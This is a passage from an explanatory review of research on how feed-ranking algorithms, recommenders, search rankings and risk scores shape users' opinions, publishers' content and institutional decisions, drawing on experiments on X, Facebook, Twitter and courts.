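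The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on come from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and finished the study, a fairly small group compared with the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed. The figures on followed accounts come from 556 people. Given the width of the intervals, the study had an 80% chance of detecting shifts of roughly 5.7, 6.7 and 8.0 points on the three opinion questions, and all three estimates are smaller than that. Statistically significant effects tend to be overestimates when a study is too small to detect them reliably, so the true shifts may well be smaller than estimated.

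These results are unlikely to be pure chance, though. Gauthier and colleagues registered the experiment in advance, and when they combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, it moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

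The researchers also collected the first 100 posts in each feed from participants who installed a browser extension. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts by news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and posts by political activists and entertainment accounts replaced many of them.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), said that the ranking favours engaging political posts, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. If so, the same kind of ranking could push opinion the other way in another country or year. Gauthier and colleagues note that the results may also depend on a platform owner's preferences. They ran their experiment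 after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he publicly endorsed Trump.

### Why removing a ranking need not undo what it did

A ranked feed can keep affecting what users see after they switch it off, because they still follow the accounts they found through it. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts, five of them run by conservative activists, and every account posts equally often. Activist posts then make up 10% of the chronological feed. The user switches to the ranked feed, finds five more activists there and follows them. When the user switches back, ten of the 55 accounts in the chronological feed are activists, and their share of posts has risen to 18%.

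A ranking algorithm can affect a person's opinions immediately, through what it shows them now, and also through changes that build up over time and remain after it is switched off. Switching the algorithm on for a new user eventually produces both effects, but switching it off for a long-time user removes only the immediate one. If the immediate effect is small, an experiment that switches the algorithm off will find almost nothing, however large the lasting effect has become.

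In Gauthier and colleagues' combined index, switching on moved opinion by 0.124 standard deviations in the conservative direction, and switching off moved it by 0.017 in the same direction. If both groups respond alike, *D* is about −0.017 and *S* about 0.141, so the lasting part accounts for nearly all of the effect. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, it would have moved opinion by about −0.124. The gap between that and the actual result is nearly three times its standard error, so the asymmetry is probably real and doesn't rest only on one estimate being statistically significant and the other not.

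The accounts people followed fit this explanation. Those whom the researchers had moved to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. At the end of the study, the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9.0 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to whom people followed.

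This doesn't prove that the new accounts changed anyone's mind, because the researchers randomised the feeds, not the accounts. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, more educated and more interested in hard news than the other group. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups comparable on such characteristics. They could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to a new one.

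Experiments in which people leave a platform provide a partial check, because leaving also cuts off the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, deactivation before the 2020 election lowered net votes for Trump, though by too little to meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance. Both results are consistent with followed accounts causing much of a platform's effect on users' opinions. But leaving Facebook also frees up time and removes messages from friends, so these experiments measure much more than the effect of the feed.

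Opinions can persist even when followed accounts don't sustain them. Someone who has come to distrust a politician may still do so after the posts stop. The standard model of performative prediction leaves out both this kind of persistence and the kind that depends on followed accounts.

The 2020 results therefore show only what happened when a ranked feed was removed for three months, mostly from people who had used one for years. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* quotes one researcher on the project as saying that the findings don't mean social media never created polarisation, only that regulating it would not be a "silver bullet". The X results are limited in a similar way. Three-quarters of participants were already using the ranked feed, and nobody measured how it affected them when they first encountered it, so applying the 5.5-point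 shift to all of X's users would be a guess.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Science*) reports an experiment on X that varied only one kind of post. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

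Both experiments ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and feeds were left unchanged for the first three. A browser extension then reordered the For You feed as it loaded. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the page for some participants, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it showed some participants extra hostile posts that agreed with their politics, which raised their exposure by 23%. The remaining participants in each experiment kept their normal feeds.

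Afterwards, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ratings were 2.11 degrees warmer among those who had seen fewer hostile posts (interval 0.15 to 4.06) and 2.48 degrees colder among those who had seen more (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but two separate experiments found effects of similar size in opposite directions, which makes the results more credible. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have guessed the purpose and answered to please the researchers.

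Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these effects with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the effects last. In answers to short questions placed within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more reported more. These differences in emotion did not appear in the final survey, but the changes in warmth did, so they lasted at least a little longer.

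Pushing down hostile posts with the extension had an effect, unlike switching to a chronological feed in the other experiments. This is probably because the extension pushed down hostile posts from every account, including those that participants had chosen to follow. A switch to a chronological feed leaves hostile posts from followed accounts in place.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects could last on several platforms. Their extension changed the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers from September 2024 to February 2025. They analysed 9,386 people, whom they had randomly assigned to normal feeds or to one of five alternatives:

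- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also pushed down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
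- **Add News** inserted articles from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings.

Together, the five feeds reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party. All five estimated effects were in the same direction, but only those of the second and last feeds were individually significant. The feeds had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news, even with the feed that added news.

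With ten main outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual test of significance even if nothing has changed. The polarisation result only just passed, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more credible because it is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with these feeds, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. An operator might therefore be able to reduce hostility a little without losing much engagement, though these figures exclude phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

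### What engagement ranking selects

Two audits of X help explain why the feeds in these experiments contained hostile posts. An audit describes what a ranking shows people but doesn't test whether their opinions change over time.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranking chose for each user with those in a chronological feed, and asked the users about both. The ranking showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking had picked.

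The researchers also tried reordering posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown users more posts that agreed with their existing views.

The second audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), studied 715 X users and found a mismatch between the For You feed and their stated values. It traced the mismatch largely to replies. Posts that people liked and reposted, and posts from accounts they followed, tended to fit their values, but the posts they replied to often did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to influence the ranking more than more common reactions did, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Someone who argued with a post was likely to see more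 posts like it.

Members of the team wrote in Stuff, a South African technology magazine, that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Ziv Epstein, the first author, told 404 Media that the reason was unclear. There may be more right-wing content on X, or Democrats may be more inclined to argue with posts they dislike.

The study was observational, so it cannot show that replying caused the mismatch, but Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, supported that explanation. Bier said the model's predictions of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that giving those predictions 15 times as much weight for friends' posts had reduced it tenfold. X has not published data that would let outsiders check the tenfold figure. If it is right, the feed participants saw in autumn 2024 differs considerably from the present one.

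### Recommended videos and search results

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues found that politically slanted video recommendations had little effect on people's opinions about policy. They also found no consistent evidence of polarisation. Their four experiments, with nearly 9,000 people, used a site built to look like YouTube, the best-known example of a supposed "rabbit hole" in which each recommended video is more extreme than the last. The site used real YouTube videos and recommendations, and the researchers varied whether the recommendations offered a balance of political views or leaned towards one side.

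This evidence is useful because the researchers controlled the recommendations, whereas records from YouTube itself mix what the site offers with what viewers look for. It counts against the idea that a short run of one-sided suggestions is enough to radicalise an ordinary viewer. It is weaker evidence about months of viewing, during which people could subscribe to new channels, or about the small number who seek out extreme videos. Liu and colleagues also acknowledged that academic experiments can't reliably detect very small effects.

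Search experiments have produced much larger effects on opinion. *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, reported five experiments in which a total of 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India researched candidates on a mock search engine. For some participants, the top results favoured one candidate; for others, they favoured the opponent or neither. The biased rankings increased support for the favoured candidate by 20% or more, and many participants showed no sign of noticing the bias.

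That 20% is a relative increase. If 50 people in 100 supported the candidate beforehand, 60 would do so afterwards, a gain of ten percentage points. This is still far larger than any effect measured on a real feed.

The conditions were unusually favourable to persuasion. The American participants chose between candidates in an Australian election, about whom most of them knew little. In one short session, they got nearly all their information from a list the researchers had slanted, then immediately stated their preferences. The Indian experiment was more realistic, since it involved eligible voters during the country's 2014 election, but they still used an artificial search engine, and the researchers recorded how they said they would vote rather than how they voted.

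Search order strongly affects which results people click, so a slanted ranking could plausibly influence someone who is undecided and looks nowhere else. How often this happens in an election is unknown. Voters also hear from campaigns, television, friends and other websites, and many have made up their minds before they search. The experiments don't show that any real search engine favours a candidate. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's results that found little evidence that the search engine confines people to one political side, although a ranking could still favour the same candidate for everyone.

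### Why the results differ

| Platform and change | Duration | People | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: chronological feed | 3 months | About 44,000 | None detected |
| Facebook and Instagram: untrustworthy sources removed | 3 months | Nearly 16,000 | None detected |
| X: algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 1,206 | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; polarisation unchanged |
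| X: algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | 3,759 | None detected |
| X: hostile posts moved down or up | 7 days | 1,256 | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Facebook, X and Reddit: five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | 9,386 | Gap between ratings of the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| YouTube-like site: slanted recommendations | Short sessions | Nearly 9,000 | Little or none |
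| Mock search engine: slanted results | One session | 4,556 | Support for the favoured candidate up by 20% or more |

Longer experiments did not find larger effects. The search experiments, which lasted minutes, found the largest effects, and two of the three-month experiments found none. This may be partly because questions asked right after exposure can pick up reactions that soon fade.

The amount of relevant content probably matters more. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, and politics and social issues made up 32% of the posts participants viewed before the reordering began. Removing three posts in 250 from a typical Facebook feed is a much weaker treatment. X is also more political than Facebook or Instagram, so a similar change in ranking there can affect more of the political information a person sees.

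People also seem easier to sway on subjects they know little about or events that are still unfolding, such as a foreign candidate or a new criminal investigation, than on party loyalty, which has usually formed over many years. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is one reason policy views shifted in their study while partisanship did not. If they are right, experiments that measure only polarisation could miss real changes in opinion.

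Many of the studies were also too small to find effects of the size that seems typical. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, 2026) describes a plan to assign 1,600 people to different feeds on the social network Bluesky. In the paper's published peer reviews, one reviewer warned that effects on political attitudes in this field are usually well below 0.1 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 21,500 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.027 standard deviations, the size that Stray and colleagues found. Stray and colleagues needed fewer partly because they measured how each person's answers changed from the start of the study, which removes much of the variation between people.

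An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny for any one person, but a platform can apply the same ranking to everyone for years. Multiplying the effect by the number of users would not give the total effect, however, because changing everyone's feed would also change what users' friends see and share. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the reduction in hostility larger. They also expect politicians, journalists and others who write for the feed to adapt to a new ranking, which they had no reason to do while it applied to only a few thousand readers.

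## How ranking changes what people publish

In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that engagement ranking affects what people write, because people learn what spreads from the messages it rewards. The commentary presents no new data. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment" for messages and thinks it could seriously damage the supply of information even if experiments find mixed effects on individual readers.

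Suppose 10% of political posts are angry, and the ranking gives an angry post 1.5 times as many views as a calm one. Angry posts then get 14.3% of views. Some publishers of calm posts see that they get fewer views and switch to angry posts or stop posting. If each month's mix of new posts matches the previous month's share of views, 14.3% of posts are angry in the second month, and these get 20% of views. After four adjustments, 36% of posts are angry and they get 46% of views, although readers' tastes haven't changed.

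The publishers in this invented example are far too responsive. Real publishers have convictions, reputations and habits, and anger may attract less attention once it is common.

### Competing for a recommender's attention

Competition for exposure doesn't have to make everyone publish the same thing. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, worked out when creators specialise and when they converge. In their model, a list of numbers *u* describes each user's tastes, with one number for each attribute, such as comedy or drama. A similar list *p* describes each item. The recommender multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results and shows each user the item with the highest total. Each creator makes one item and earns

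profit = number of users shown the item − ‖*p*‖^*β*

The length of the vector *p*, written ‖*p*‖, represents quality, and the vector's direction represents genre. The exponent *β*, which is at least 1, sets how steeply costs rise with quality.

Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which no creator can gain by changing strategy alone. Creators can't all settle on fixed items, because a rival could make something very slightly better and take the audience, so they vary their output at random. For two equally large groups of users whose tastes lie at an angle *θ* to each other, an equilibrium with a single genre exists exactly when

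*β* ≤ 2/(1 − cos *θ*)

"Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems" models creators competing for users when a recommender shows each user the content that best fits their tastes. In the model, the cost of producing content rises as a power of its quality. With two equally sized groups of users, creators all work in one genre unless the exponent exceeds a limit, which depends on the angle between the groups' tastes. The limit is 2 if the groups have nothing in common (90°), 4 at 60° and about 15 at 30°. Above it, creators spread across several genres.

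Suppose one user likes only comedy and another likes only drama. A pure comedy worth 1 to the first user costs 1 to make. A film worth 1 to both has a length of √2, so it costs 1.41 if *β* is 1. That is 0.71 per user, so blending the genres is cheaper. If *β* is 3, the film costs 2.83, or 1.41 per user, and specialising is cheaper. The number of creators doesn't affect which outcome occurs. Creators who all make the same genre compete away their profits, while specialists can keep some.

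In the model, tastes are fixed, the recommender has perfect information about them, and all creators face the same costs. The recommender also ranks items by their value to users. If it ranked them by predicted replies instead, "quality" would mean whatever draws replies, and creators would compete to supply that.

Some creators may leave instead of adapting. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents an economic model in which creators know more about their own ability than the platform does. The platform responds by concentrating exposure on the most able creators, which can drive out whole categories of content.

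### Learning from likes

Ordinary users have no analytics team, but they can see their likes and shares. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this feedback teaches people to express more outrage. The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, meaning emotions such as anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users who had tweeted about either Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court or United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger.

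When likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, say from 5 to 10 per tweet, the user expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. This estimate accounts for how often the user tweeted, how many followers they had, their recent outrage and the feedback on their other tweets. People with longer histories on Twitter responded less to recent feedback, possibly because they had already learned what their followers reward, so it would be wrong to compound the figure day after day.

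The Twitter data can't prove that likes caused the outrage, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 120 people each, on a simulated Twitter. Participants read 12 tweets from a new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it increasingly often. People can evidently learn what an audience rewards, though the incentive makes this weaker evidence about how they behave on their own accounts.

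The tweets that participants read beforehand also affected their choices. In the first experiment, those who had seen a mostly outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by about five to one on their first choice, before they had received any likes. A change in the pool of posts may therefore influence even people who pay no attention to how many likes their own posts get.

Brady and colleagues didn't vary a ranking algorithm in any of these studies. Their case against ranking depends on the further claim that ranking determines how many people see a post and therefore how many can like it. That claim is hard to dispute, but no one has measured how much this effect contributes to outrage.

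### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-known example of publishers adapting to a ranking comes from Facebook. In January 2018 it announced that News Feed would promote "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, described internal memos that gave another reason, a fall in comments, likes and reshares during 2017.

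Under Facebook's internal point system, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied these points according to how the people involved were connected. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post on things that white people say. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all those comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes before any multipliers. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

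Political parties told Facebook much the same. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

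Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that a team was working to limit this. In spring 2020 the company stopped giving civic and health posts a boost when they were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this change to other posts if it reduced "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), the company's engagement metric. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

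Publishers had a motive to blame the algorithm, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. The Polish party's admission is more persuasive because it doesn't flatter the party, but it is still one team's estimate of its own posts. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, so it can't be attributed to the ranking.

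Other data also leave the cause unclear. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a jump in shares of local Republican parties' posts compared with Democratic ones, although Democrats posted more often. The jump came towards the end of 2018, months after Facebook announced the change, and one of the researchers said they couldn't establish its cause without access to the algorithm.

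Some publishers lost much more than BuzzFeed. Traffic to Topix, a site known for local forums, fell by 53%, and more than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the change had finally convinced them they couldn't rely on Facebook. If news outlets respond by posting less, people will see less news even if the ranking doesn't change again. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) therefore stresses that measuring the effect of later changes requires accounting for how much news outlets post.

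### Experiments with creators

Randomly giving some creators more exposure avoids much of this uncertainty. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. For two weeks, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of tweets from one third of these users by 16. Users in this group received an average of 724 likes, replies and retweets, compared with 269 for the others. The median was 8 in both groups, so most of the extra attention went to a minority.

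Over the following two weeks, the boosted users spent about six minutes (1%) more on Twitter. Most people barely responded to extra engagement. The average user spent about 8 more seconds on the site for each additional like, reply or retweet, but the most responsive 1% each spent over two minutes more. Engagement also led people to post more. The experiment didn't measure tone, so it doesn't show whether anyone became angrier.

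Going viral is a much larger reward than a few extra likes. Using data from Reddit and TikTok, Srinivasan (2023) found that people more than doubled their rate of posting for a month after going viral. The two results are compatible if a few extra likes hardly matter to most people but sudden fame does.

*Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment that randomly assigned upvotes on the programming site Stack Overflow, points out that an upvote can affect its recipient's motivation and also changes what other users see. An upvoted question may then attract answers it would not otherwise have received. An increase in the asker's later activity could therefore come from the approval, the extra answers or both.

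For *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) hired 149 freelance writers to summarise scientific research. Each could earn a $5 bonus under one of three randomly assigned conditions: a reader answered questions about the research correctly, clicked to learn more, or expected the summary to be among the most shared.

| Outcome | Paid to inform | Paid for clicks | Paid to go viral |
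|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate statements per summary | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Summaries with exclamation marks | 5% | 28% | 28% |
| Readers who clicked for more | 20% | 25% | 24% |
| Correct answers from readers of the summary alone | Baseline | 5.5 points lower | 6.8 points lower |

Writers paid for attention made no more factual errors about the research than other writers. They left out details and added material of their own, often to make the research seem relevant to the reader. People who clicked through learned more, but most didn't click. The experiment is strong evidence that rewarding attention changes what professionals write. However, Serra-Garcia told the writers exactly what would earn the bonus, whereas creators on a platform have to work it out.

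Creators may also misjudge what a ranking system favours. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, describe earlier research in which creators who believed that algorithms favour provocative content adjusted their work accordingly. A platform could therefore encourage provocation if creators believe its ranking favours it, even if its ranking does not. *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem* (2026) found that videos of child influencers with scripted conflict or emotional bait tended to get more engagement, while open product promotion did not. This shows that creators have an incentive to use conflict and emotional bait, but not that they changed their videos because of it.

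### What user experiments leave out

The feed experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X compared users with different feeds, but everyone drew on the same pool of posts. Let *E*(*f*, *s*) be the share of angry posts that a user sees with feed *f* when the pool is *s*. Such an experiment measures

*E*(ranked, *s*₁) − *E*(chronological, *s*₁)

where *s*₁ is the pool that has developed under ranking. The full effect of ranking is

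*E*(ranked, *s*₁) − *E*(chronological, *s*₀)

where *s*₀ is the pool that would exist if nobody's feed were ranked. In the example of the angry posts, the experiment would compare 46% with 36% and find a difference of 10 percentage points. The full effect is 36 points, because angry posts made up only 10% of the original pool. The other 26 points reach both groups equally and cancel out.

This is another form of interference. Recruiting more participants doesn't remove it, nor does running the experiment longer if few readers have the new feed. The error can also hide benefits, since a ranking that rewarded careful reporting might do more good than a test on individual users could detect.

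Clementson's argument therefore explains how these experiments could miss a large effect, but their null results are not evidence that such an effect exists. Any such effect has to be measured separately.

### Designs that could detect it

Researchers could randomise creators, as in the Twitter experiment, and compare what they publish. For example, a platform could give replies less weight when ranking posts by half of all creators, then measure how hostile those creators' posts become. However, each reader sees only one list, so the platform has to combine posts ranked under two different rules. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) tries to solve this problem. Creators in one group may also copy those in the other.

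Because exposure is relative, the results of boosting a small share of creators can't be scaled up to the whole platform. Mummalaneni and colleagues note that multiplying everyone's scores by 16 would leave the order unchanged. Their experiment boosted only about 0.8% of active users, so it had little effect on the rest.

Another approach is to split readers and creators together, so that each group of creators mainly serves readers under the same ranking rule. This works best if the groups have few connections between them, such as speakers of different languages. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes such a split on a short-video platform where people upload over 4 million videos a day. Even at that scale, the number of active creators changed too slowly for a single experiment to detect, so the researchers relied on a longer one.

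A platform could also change the ranking for whole regions at randomly chosen times. Publishers in each region would then have a reason to adapt, and researchers could compare their posts before and after the change. Facebook has already varied its ranking by country, making some changes to the reshare boost in Ethiopia and Myanmar before it considered a wider rollout. But it didn't choose those countries at random, so comparing them with others could be misleading.

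Regional experiments also need many regions. If 1% of the variation in how people post is between regions, a region with a million users provides only about as much information as 100 independent users. Twenty such regions would be equivalent to about 2,000 independent users, and one election or riot could distort the result.

### Similar problems without engagement ranking

Audience feedback may influence what people publish more than ranking does. Munger, a political scientist, argues that the feedback audiences give producers is by far the largest effect of social media. If readers like and share hostile posts, publishers can learn to write them however the feed ranks posts.

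*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulates 500 social media users for 10,000 steps. Each user was played by a language model with a persona based on a respondent to a US election survey, and could write posts about news headlines, repost others' posts and follow other users. Users mostly followed members of their own party, a few of them gathered most of the followers, and the more partisan ones had slightly more influence. The paper concludes that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms.

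However, their basic platform had a simple form of engagement ranking. Half of each user's feed was popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The version that replaced the popular posts with the newest ones is a better test of their claim.

| Measure | Popular posts | Newest posts |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of followers (0 = equal, 1 = one user has them all) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
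| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 |
| Preference for following one's own party | Strong | No weaker |
| Link between partisanship and influence | Weak | Stronger |

In the simulation, engagement ranking accounted for much of the concentration of attention but not for the division by party. The correlation between partisanship and follower numbers was 0.11 in the basic version, so partisanship explained only about 1% of the variation.

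The simulation is less informative about how publishers adapt, because its users wrote from their personas, recent posts and the news, and had no incentive to gain an audience. *CHASE* (2026) simulates creators who revise their content over 20 rounds to rank higher under a fixed language-model ranker. Rankings became a poorer guide to quality over time. But these creators received clearer feedback than real ones do, and part of the decline may be due to features of the content that the researchers didn't measure.

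Simulations of this kind can show that a few simple rules are enough to produce a pattern, but not that the same rules produce it on Facebook or X. Language models have also learned from text people wrote on real platforms, so simulated users may reproduce habits that engagement ranking helped to create, even when the simulation doesn't use that ranking.

Comparisons with human experiments can make results from simulated users more credible. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) exposed 13,835 simulated users to posts from X and tested three ways of promoting verified news. The effects of adding news to feeds were mostly in the same direction as in a comparable study with people, and similar in size for the amount of news added. Moving news higher in the feed worked best in the simulation, but the comparison with people didn't cover it. The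 paper recommends using simulations to choose which changes to test on people, which is a more modest use than explaining what has already happened on real platforms.

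## When people and institutions follow the same scores

Unlike people scrolling through a feed, judges, doctors, recruiters and landlords often see the system's score, and they usually have the authority to overrule it. The score's influence depends on whether they would have decided differently without it and on how many other institutions use it.

### How a score can settle a decision that a person signs

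Suppose a recruiter receives 2,400 applications for one job and software recommends 1,400 of them. Reading every application for three minutes would take 120 hours, which is more time than the recruiter has. Nobody has ordered the recruiter to follow the software, but the recruiter reads only the recommended applications, and the other 1,000 people receive a rejection with the recruiter's name on it.

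These figures are close to real ones. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 156 employers used it for 1,746 positions, which attracted an average of 2,404 applications each. The software scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5, who made up 58.2% of applicants for the average position. The researchers think employers could not have read every application, but they don't know how hiring managers used the recommendations. Recruiters seem to disagree with rankings more when they have less to read. In earlier research on smaller pools, recruiters shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18 to 31% of the time.

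Defaults can have the same effect as a heavy workload. If a case goes ahead as scored unless an official objects, the official accepts the score by doing nothing and may have to write down a reason for objecting. Courts have begun to consider who counts as making the decision in such cases, in disputes over credit scores in the EU and Workday's hiring software in the United States.

Officials also follow scores because they fear blame. An official whose decision turns out to be wrong can point to the score only if they followed it. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, interviewed judges in Virginia, where courts use scores that predict reoffending. Many said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score might therefore protect a lenient judge. This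 could explain why average sentences fell after Virginia's courts adopted a risk score for sex offenders, even though the score allowed judges only to lengthen sentences. Stevenson and Doleac offer this as one possible explanation but did not test it.

People may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Someone may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. But following a score isn't always a sign of bias. If a score is right 90% of the time and an unaided person 80%, it makes sense for that person to follow it in most cases. To tell the difference, researchers can take cases where the recommendation is wrong and compare people who saw it with people who judged the same cases without it. If the first group does worse, the recommendation has misled them.

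### Why override rates can mislead

Override rates alone don't show whether people are in control, although an operator may cite frequent overrides as evidence that they are, and a critic may cite rare ones as evidence that they aren't. Suppose two caseworkers each accept 90% of a system's recommendations. Without the system, the first would have made the recommended decision in 89% of cases and the second in only 50%. The system may have changed almost none of the first caseworker's decisions, but it changed at least 40% of the second's.

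Measuring this difference requires cases in which the decision-maker doesn't see the recommendation. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, created such cases in an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on nine factors covering age and criminal history, helps determine which option is recommended. Court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit.

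Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the recommendations with the judge's decisions in 1,891 cases:

| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

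The judge agreed with the software's recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in about three-quarters of cases when shown it (second column). Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge imposed cash bail about as often with the recommendation as without it, though apparently on a slightly different set of people.

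The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following them automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would not have committed a crime if released without it. The judge therefore seems to have had good reason to disagree with them. Imai and colleagues also found evidence, which they describe as only suggestive, that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

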